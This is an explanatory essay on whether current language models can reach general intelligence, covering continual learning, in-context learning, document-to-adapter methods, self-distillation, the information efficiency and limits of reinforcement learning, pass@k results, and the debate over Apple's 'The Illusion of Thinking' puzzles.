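The most important of several objections from readers is that a model that writes out its reasoning isn't limited to one pass through its layers. Each token it writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so a network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layer-steps in sequence. For example, it could write "a matrix turns one vector into another", and its lower layers could then build on that statement.

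Byrnes replies that textbooks already contain such sentences, so the model's notes are just more textbook, which it reads each time "with fresh eyes". He is right that a note helps only a reader who can understand it. But a model could try many explanations and keep those that work for it, whereas textbook authors write for people. How much the model could learn this way depends on how many steps separate the new field from what it already knows, and no one has measured that for linear algebra.

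A related objection is that stored activations can serve the same purpose as new weights. As a transformer reads, it keeps the values that each layer computed for earlier tokens and can use them when processing later ones. A good explanation of "matrix" might therefore produce a rich representation that the model can use from then on. Byrnes answers that each layer can use only what lower layers computed, so the first layer always starts from the bare tokens. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the written text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, one token can carry at most 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in a layer's activations. The reader who raised the objection accepts this limit but thinks models might manage despite it.

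The same reader argues that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes it can learn from, and to notice when an explanation hasn't worked. He concedes that current models are bad at this and that the training would be inefficient, but points out that human progress in linear algebra was slow and messy too. Byrnes still thinks that no text, however it was written, could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass, which would mean that better note-taking wouldn't help.

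The last objection concerns the thought experiment's importance rather than its validity. Automating AI research may not require a new field as deep as linear algebra, because researchers can still find plenty of easy improvements using existing concepts from statistics and machine learning.

### Whether a network can copy a learner

A simple case shows how fixed weights can reproduce one weight update. A prompt gives two examples, in which an input of 1 produces 2 and an input of 2 produces 4, and asks for the output for 3. Take a learner that predicts w times the input, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error, with a step size of 0.2, moves it to

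w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

so it predicts 6. A network can get the same answer without having a w to update. It multiplies each example's output by the example's input and by the new input, adds the results and scales the total:

0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6.

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, can compute sums of this kind. A second step must start from the result of the first, so it requires more layers.

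Byrnes cites *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, which he accepts. He thinks future LLMs might match what a group of human geniuses could learn in a minute, but not what they could learn in a hundred years.

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation, in which a transformer learns to imitate the recorded progress of reinforcement learning agents. If the transformer learned how the agents improve, it should be able to improve at new tasks without changing its weights. Byrnes doubts that it learned this, because the training and test tasks were simple and very similar. He compares the transformer to someone who needs only two tries to beat a video game opponent after watching a friend take twenty. That person has learned how to beat the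 opponent, which is different from learning how to learn.

He proposes a test to separate the two, in which researchers would cut off the training records well before the teacher stops improving, then see whether the student surpasses the best play in those records, as the teacher did. A reader offered a graph from a later paper as an example of this, but conceded that he had misread it. The same reader pointed to OmniRL, a system that learned from many randomly generated tasks and then adapted to unfamiliar ones. This is better evidence of learning to learn, although OmniRL did not beat good agents trained directly on each task.

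### Moving a document into the weights

Other researchers accept that the weights should change and try to reduce the computing resources this takes. Most of them use a LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation") adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The model replaces a table of weights W with W + αBA, where B and A are two narrow tables and α sets the strength of the addition. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow tables have a width of 8, the adapter has about 66,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

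Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to read a document and produce such an adapter directly. The training compared two copies of the same model, one with the document in its prompt and one with only the adapter, and brought the answers of the copy with the adapter closer to those of the copy with the document. Once trained, the second network could turn a new document into an adapter in less than a second.

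In one test, researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text and asked a model with 2 billion weights to recall it from the adapter alone. Recall remained nearly perfect up to 40,000 tokens, although the model can read only about 8,000 in its prompt and no training text had more than 256. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of its performance with the passage in its prompt. On longer documents that require combining facts, it reached 86%. With ordinary training on 25 generated questions per document, it reached 75%, and the training took almost eight minutes.

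Byrnes called these ideas "cool" but said they aren't real continual learning in his sense. The test results so far support him. The tests measure how well a model can use a document it no longer sees, and the target is how well it does with the document in its prompt. If the model couldn't understand a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, training it to give the same answers without the textbook wouldn't help. The tests also don't show one adapter building on another.

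Later work extends the method to larger models and repeated updates. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. When reproducing unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures memory, and the next step is to test the adapters on real tasks. *vSFT* (2026) has an agent repeatedly update its adapter in response to a supervisor's comments. Repeated updates come closer to what Byrnes describes, if later ones build on earlier ones.

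### A model that teaches itself from examples

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model as its own teacher. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer, while the student, the same model, sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. As with DAgger, the corrections apply to situations the learner's own output led to. The researchers expected this to cause less forgetting than copying the expert's text, because the teacher's responses stay closer to what the model would have written anyway.

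Researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool and clinical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on a skill dropped as soon as training moved on. They also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

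| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

A model can therefore store new facts in its weights and use them for other purposes. But giving the model the right article worked slightly better, so it didn't need to store the facts in its weights to answer these questions, as long as the software could find the article.

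Learning the three skills partly meets Byrnes's definition, since the weights changed permanently and the changes accumulated. However, an expert supplied every example, and the teacher can pass on only what the model understands from reading an example. With a 3-billion-weight version of the model, which is worse at learning from its prompt, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It beat fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and some forgetting remained.

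Facts that replace old ones are harder. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights. Four of its settings bear on the choice between notes and weights:

- Unrelated subjects: the model learned tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt, gained almost 40% on finance and lost nearly all of it after the biology stage. Only self-distillation ended with all three scores at or above their starting values.
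- Changed facts: the model had to learn what had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia while keeping what hadn't. Under self-distillation, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most changes, but its score on unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without a matching loss on the others.
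- Weak signals: the model predicted from company filings whether a share price would rise. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, where chance is about 50%, although few years remained to test by then. GRPO got worse, probably because luck decided many of its rewards.
- Chains of actions: in an email program, each step depended on what the model had done before. A file of advice from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes raised the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40%, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains.

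The poor result for self-distillation on changed facts doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because the facts about disasters in their work had no older versions to replace. This study also used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards the old facts. The study's conclusion that different kinds of change call for different methods fits the results well, but the ranking of methods might not hold for larger models or for models that reason before answering.

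*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests whether models can do more than repeat new information. Its benchmark, ImprintBench, covers news, changes to open-source software and users' personal histories. A model has to acquire facts, replace outdated ones, resolve indirect references, combine new facts with old knowledge, identify relevant facts without being prompted, and identify gaps in its knowledge. Both retrieval and training methods failed in systematic ways, so storing a fact in the weights doesn't by itself ensure that a model will use it well.

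### Notes and weights on the same tasks

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A system worked through 200 rounds of puzzles based on 25 rules, with a new grid each round so that it couldn't reuse an old answer. It received one penalty point for each wrong answer and each worked example it requested, and 16 for failing a puzzle. The researchers then froze the system and tested it on the same rules and on 100 new ones. The score is the percentage by which the system reduced its penalty points compared with a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. If the copy receives 10 points and the system receives 7, the score is 30%.

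Notes helped with familiar rules, but only when the model kept the right notes. Qwen3.5-9B saved nothing measurable with its own notes. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 25%, which rose to 74% when the researchers told it to write, check and store a program for each rule. On new rules, no system that relied on notes saved a measurable amount, even though the new rules shared many building blocks with the old ones.

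The researchers also trained Qwen's weights with DAgger, using GLM as the expert. Qwen then saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on new ones, and solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the harness. But the untrained model solved only 22 to 33 when given written guidance instead, so training must also have taught Qwen something about the puzzles.

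This is a small-scale example of the separation Byrnes describes between information and knowledge. The notes recorded particular rules, while the change in the weights made the model better at finding rules. Most of the runs used small models on the easiest version of ARC, so notes might still do this for a stronger model. But GPT-6 Luna, a more capable model, also failed to improve on new rules with any of three harnesses.

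The model in that experiment still needed a better solver to copy. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation without a stronger teacher, and neither worked. Google's Nested Learning, which lets some weights change faster than others, addresses forgetting rather than the need for a teacher. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it probably makes a model "forget a little bit less". He says a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was solving.

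One reader suggested to Byrnes that a model could learn something in its context, train its weights on the result and repeat. Byrnes replied that if this worked, the continual learning would come from the program running the training, but he doubted that a closed system of LLMs could put new concepts into its own weights this way. Another reader pointed to a recent system that makes progress in mathematics. Byrnes noted that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people developed mathematics without such a program.

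## Whether reinforcement learning makes up for imitation

Pretraining gives a model no feedback on whether its own answers would work. Reinforcement learning (RL) adds that feedback, at least for problems where a program can check the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it already learned from text.

### How a model practises

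In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems by comparing groups of its own attempts, as DeepSeek does. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, using at most 8,192 tokens per solution, and a program scored each solution 1 or 0. Training then raised or lowered the probability of each solution's tokens according to its advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where r is the solution's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the eight solutions to that problem. The updated model then wrote the next batch of solutions.

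If two of the eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Over 450 steps, the model wrote about 460,000 solutions, or around 230 per problem. Its single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%.

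A student who works through a textbook with the answers at the back does something similar. She tries a problem, checks the answer and changes how she approaches the next one. But she can usually find the line where she went wrong, whereas the model gets one score for the whole solution. Training therefore makes correct steps less likely if the solution ends in an arithmetic slip, and reinforces dead ends if the model still reaches the right answer. These errors average out over many attempts, which is one reason the model needs far more attempts at the same problem than most students would make.

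Sutskever told Patel that a model trained this way does "no learning at all" until it has proposed a solution, even if that takes hundreds of thousands of steps. With a value function, it could learn that an approach was a bad choice as soon as it gave up on it. He expects value functions to become useful for LLMs. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author calls speculative, says people have tried value functions and found that they work less well than comparing groups of attempts.

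Machines that learn from experience can also need far more of it than people do. A reporter for Transformer qualified for her driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system, which isn't an LLM, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. At 30 miles an hour, that distance would take over 130,000 times as long. But Waymo's system keeps learning from its trips, unlike an LLM with fixed weights.

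### Sutton's case against starting from imitation

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main methods of RL and won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks developers are adding RL to the wrong foundation. He argued in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that intelligence requires a goal, because without one there is no right or wrong thing to do. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, since predicting a token doesn't change anything in the world.

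He also argued that imitation doesn't test what a model has learned against the world. An LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen if it acted. If a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model's weights don't change. Sutton wants systems that act, observe the consequences and keep adjusting for as long as they run. He and David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, call the period when such systems become dominant the "era of experience".

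Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning a set of reasonable first guesses that trial and error can then improve. If only one answer of ten tokens is correct, a system that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 will find it about once in 10^51 attempts, while a pretrained model might find it once in twenty. Yue and colleagues similarly argue that RL could start from scratch in Go or Atari games, but that language has so many possible actions that a system starting from scratch would almost never earn a reward.

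Sutton objects to calling what a model learns in pretraining a "prior", because a prior has to be a belief about some truth and pretraining doesn't define what is true. That is fair for pretraining alone. But once RL begins, the checking program defines what is right, and the model's first guesses become the kind of testable hint that Sutton says prior knowledge should be. He accepts that a model searching for a proof has a goal, but he thinks mathematics is a special case because it is about working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas people have to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting. So his objection is strongest for work that no program can check.

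Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks they begin by imitating the people around them. Sutton sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone showing them the right movements. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out by reasoning alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but considers such imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with animals such as squirrels. Though it may be small compared with everything an animal learns, it matters a great deal for AGI, because most of the tasks in definitions of AGI, such as programming and mathematics, depend on what people learned from other people.

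Sutton's last argument is that AI methods built on human knowledge have kept losing to general methods that can use more computing power, as he observed in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". AlphaZero, for instance, surpassed AlphaGo without using human games. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful but in practice always has been, possibly because researchers become attached to it. The AlphaZero precedent is weaker than it looks, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and the rules always determine who won. A system learning law from scratch would have no such opponent, and no rules that always determine whether it succeeded.

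### How much a pass or a fail can teach

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in learning whether it succeeded is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If someone shows the learner the right answer instead, the learner gains −log₂ p bits. The two amounts move in opposite directions as a task gets harder:

| Success rate | Pass or fail | Seeing the right answer |
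|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

At a success rate of 1%, a pass is very informative but rare, and a failure only confirms what was already likely. This also helps explain why self-play worked so well in Go. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games, so each result carries close to one bit of information however strong the program becomes.

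An LLM has no such opponent in most of its tasks. If it makes eight attempts at a problem and each has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt takes a million tokens, the model has to write about 100 million tokens, on average, for one success.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning (RL) and from pretraining. He estimates that each pretraining token provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of the text. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, he estimates that RL provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining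 does.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A bit about whether a solution works may also be far more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes this second point in reply to Ord and to Patel, who has made a similar calculation. It argues that pretraining supplies a huge number of bits, but most have little to do with any particular task, while the few bits in RL all concern success. It adds that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered.

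Yue and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can improve greatly with few bits of feedback. In the first 150 steps, the model wrote 153,600 solutions. Each got a pass or a fail, so the scores contained at most 153,600 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. The model's success rate on MATH500, a separate set of problems, rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. Nobody could teach mathematics to a network with random weights using that little feedback. The model must already have had most of what it needed to solve the problems, and part of the gain may have come from putting answers in the right format.

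The blog post also concludes that RL works when the required change is small. Developers therefore increasingly add a stage before RL, called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the later tasks, so that some of its attempts succeed from the start of RL.

Ord suspects that the low information rate also makes RL narrow. DeepMind's Atari system became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Patel put this to Sutton, who replied that the developers had never aimed for one agent that could play every game. But he thinks no current method, with or without RL, reliably produces good generalisation.

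### What a model can do in 256 attempts

If RL needs occasional successes to start from, it may only be making those successes more frequent. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with a success rate of p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

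One model can have a higher pass@1 than another and still solve fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 50%, but its pass@50 has fallen from 92% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
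|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The researchers found the same in other model families and in programming and visual reasoning. On a set of 30 competition problems, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses explain only a little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in that set and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Making the RL-trained model's output more varied didn't close the gap.

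Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of RL doesn't create new ways of reasoning. Distillation did raise the whole pass@k curve, because the model was copying solutions from a stronger one. They say the pretrained prior makes success possible but also keeps most of what the model tries close to what it already knew. Their conclusion applies to the methods of early 2025 on models of up to 32 billion weights, and they leave open whether much more training would change it.

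Later work supports the main finding. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model usually fails but can solve over repeated attempts. Cai and colleagues also cite a contrary finding that longer, carefully controlled RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

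Their own method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about twenty of them, and then ran RL. The new ideas came from a teacher, so this doesn't show that RL can get past the limit by itself, but it suggests that a model may need very little outside help to do so.

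Pass@256 can also overstate a base model's ability, because one right answer in 256 is of little use unless someone can tell which one it is. And because errors can compound on long tasks, RL could let a model finish tasks it could almost never finish before, even if it only made the model more reliable at each step.

### New combinations of old skills

Experiments with invented tasks can show more clearly whether RL adds anything, because the researchers know everything the model has seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. RL then improved pass@1 on problems of that length but never pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those and on problems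 with 15 to 20. RL on problems with 17 to 20, where the model almost never succeeded, was much less effective.

Zhang and colleagues call the middle range the edge of competence. They think this reconciles the earlier findings, since standard mathematics and programming tests cover material that is already common in base models' pretraining data. In another test, they presented the same kinds of problem in an unfamiliar setting. RL transferred the model's skills to the new setting if about 1% of the pretraining data came from it, but not if the share was 0.1% or less.

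Other experiments have found similar gains on new combinations:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number game in which players have to reach a target by combining given numbers. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, although some lopsided structures remained difficult.
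- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had a model write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After RL, it succeeded on 60% to 70% of problems that combined features in new ways, such as a box that both rotates and moves, compared with almost none before. On kinds of motion that required discovering a new principle, its success rate stayed close to zero.
- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared RL with fine-tuning alone on chains of functions. RL's average advantage on unfamiliar chains was 40.3%, and it was much smaller on familiar ones. Training on whole chains helped far more than training on the separate functions.

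*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two things before starting RL: how often a model produces complete solutions, and whether it can carry out each part separately. If it can do both, RL makes its successes more frequent. If it can do the parts but rarely puts them together, RL may teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the parts, it probably needs other training first.

Knowing the parts isn't enough for RL to work, however. In Qu's own tests on three small models, some could perform every part reliably but failed to improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of worked examples combining the parts was enough for RL to start improving them. Complete solutions become rarer as the number of parts grows. If a model picks the right next part one time in ten, it completes a two-part solution once in 100 attempts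 but a five-part one only once in 100,000.

The results on invented tasks count against the claim that RL can only repeat what the base model could already do. They also show where RL stops working, at least in small models. Zhang and colleagues recommend raising the difficulty as the model improves, so that each new skill brings harder problems within range. This might get around the limit, but nobody has shown how far it can go, or whether it ever leads to the kind of new principle that the bouncing-object problems required.

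### Training environments modelled on the tests

Developers choose what a model practises in RL, whereas in pretraining they could use nearly all the text they had. Sutskever thinks this choice may explain why models do well on difficult tests but make baffling mistakes at work. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first one.

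Sutskever has heard that every company has teams that only create new RL environments (tasks with a way of scoring them). Companies want good results on release day, so he thinks the teams take inspiration from the public tests, probably without intending to. Patel joked that the real reward hackers are the researchers. Sutskever offers this as one possible explanation, and another is that RL makes models too single-minded. Both problems would do more damage if models also generalise poorly, as he believes they do.

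Ord makes the related claim that models improved most in mathematics and programming because companies chose to train on those subjects. He gives no data on what companies trained on, but they clearly emphasized these subjects, since programs can check the answers. Signs that developers had trained models on puzzles similar to ARC's also fit Sutskever's suggestion.

Yue and colleagues' results are mixed. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's success rate rose by 16.4 points on training problems but only 3.2 points on new problems from the same collection, so most of the later improvement was limited to problems it had already seen. Earlier training helped almost as much on new problems as on old ones, and the gain carried over to MATH500. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach skills that transfer within a subject, but too much training on a fixed set of problems can stop adding to them.

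This doesn't show whether practice modelled on programming contests makes a better software engineer. To test that, researchers would need to train two copies of a model for the same length of time, one on environments resembling the tests and the other on a broader mix. They would then compare the copies on real work that neither set of environments resembles. If Sutskever is right, the first copy would score higher on the tests but do worse on the real work.

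The remedy depends on why the gap exists. If the environments are too narrow, developers can build more varied ones. Patel suggested that a better method might let a model learn enough from one environment to improve in others, as a person does. Adding environments is expensive but requires no new idea, while his alternative might well require one.

### What new mathematics can show

RL has its best chance of going beyond human text in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory or an expert's opinion. Patel cited, as an example against Sutton, a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are new to the contestants, but the people who set them know the solutions, so a proof of something nobody had proved before is stronger evidence. Recent models have produced some proofs of this kind.

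The model can't have copied such a proof, but it may have assembled it from known techniques, which is also how mathematicians prove most theorems. In Qu's scheme, this would be a new combination of old parts, the kind of gain that RL has produced on invented tasks. Only a proof that introduced a useful new concept would show that models can also supply missing parts.

A new proof also doesn't show how much RL contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem many times and check whether it ever succeeded. They would also need to know how many problems the trained model had attempted. Ten correct proofs of new theorems in twenty attempts would be evidence of a very different ability from ten in a million.

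Sutton could accept all of this without changing his mind about the physical world. A model can test thousands of proofs in an afternoon, but if it proposes a drug, the clinical trial may take years and produce a single result.

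## When a difference in training limits progress, and what failures show

LLMs can differ from people in how they learn without this limiting what they become. Arguments that the difference blocks AGI often go straight from the difference to the limit. Critics rarely spell out the steps in between, but their arguments need all four of these conditions to hold:

- Effect: the difference changes what the system can do, not only how it does it.
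- Need: AGI requires the missing ability.
- Persistence: larger models, more data and more reinforcement learning don't close the gap.
- No substitute: nothing that developers can add to the model, such as a tool, a store of notes or a second program, supplies the ability or makes it unnecessary.

If any condition fails, the difference doesn't block AGI, though it may still make it slower or more expensive to build. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by a method that no school teaches and still gets the right sum, so no ability is missing. People's way of doing a task may not be the only way. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress the difference between a mechanism that is enough for a task and one that the task requires. They show that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for certain visual reasoning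 tasks, although earlier work had suggested they were.

The argument needs every condition to hold, so it is less likely to be right than any one of them. If the first condition has a 70% chance of holding, and each later one has a 70% chance if those before it hold, the whole argument has only a 24% chance of being right.

The conditions apply very differently to the differences that critics mention most:

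| Difference | Effect | Need | Persistence | No substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-probability tasks | Holds: models make more mistakes when the right answer is unlikely text | Probably holds, since original work is often unusual | Partly holds: o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones but still did worse on unlikely answers | Fails for ciphers, which a short program can decode |
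| Sample efficiency | Holds where practice is scarce | Depends on the definition of AGI | Unclear: GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people, but after an unknown amount of practice | Fails where practice is cheap to generate, may hold where each attempt takes months |
| Continual learning | Holds for skills that people build up over years | Holds for jobs that depend on such skills | Holds for larger models with fixed weights, if Byrnes is right | Unclear: notes preserve facts, but may not replace learning a deep new field |
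| Physical skill | Holds for models trained only on text | Fails if AGI covers only intellectual tasks | Unclear | Probably fails, since developers can add video, robot recordings or a separate control system |

The lack of continual learning is the strongest candidate for a difference that blocks progress, because making a model larger doesn't make its weights change during use. But the last condition holds only if every future method of updating the weights also fails, and Byrnes himself expects someone to find one that works. His argument therefore counts only against reaching AGI with today's methods.

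### When a failure is evidence of a limit

Two of the conditions, persistence and the lack of a substitute, are partly about the future, so nobody can check them directly. Critics usually point to things that current models get wrong. Such a failure is better evidence of a limit if someone used a theory to predict it before the test. A researcher who tries 200 tasks on a model that fails 5% of them for unrelated reasons will have ten failures, and she can probably think of a theory to fit them. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by working out which ciphers should be hard before testing any.

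The failure should also persist in later models. If next-token prediction causes a weakness, we would expect it to last as long as developers train models that way, whereas a flaw specific to one model may disappear with the next release. The failure should persist in a better harness too, because a model that has the ability may still fail if it loses its notes or runs out of space. And people should succeed under the same conditions. If they also fail without pen and paper, the test may only show that the task is hard.

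Harnesses and human comparisons matter because a test measures performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, while a claim about limits concerns competence, what the system is able to do. Linguists make this distinction about speakers. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that a machine may fail because of the test's constraints rather than because it lacks the underlying ability. GPT-4's trouble with reordered alphabets is an example, since it did about as well as people once it could run a program to keep track of positions.

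The distinction also applies to successes, because a model can pass a test by remembering the answer. A defender of LLMs could abuse the distinction by calling every failure a performance problem, so that no result would count against the models. To avoid this, the defender should say what change would let the model succeed, and then make the change.

More detailed scoring makes it easier to see what to change. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, which helps distinguish agents that mistype from agents that click in the wrong place. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld benchmark, which checks only the final result.

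### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published what became one of the most disputed claims about the limits of LLMs. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi: the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
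- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, mostly with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, models without long reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

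In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near that point they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

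Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, that the experiment was at fault. The most damaging objection was that the original paper counted some impossible puzzles as failures, since River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

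Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short because the full list of moves was too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 8 disks takes around 2,550 tokens and the one for 12 disks around 41,000, so both fit within the limit. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested the models misjudged how much space they had. But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, incomplete list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early in the lists, typically around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with 10.

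A constant error rate per move could also look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, it solves the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8, and almost never with 10. Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness in choosing tokens. The model still collapsed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% with ordinary sampling. This rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but a model can still get a small share of moves wrong without any randomness.

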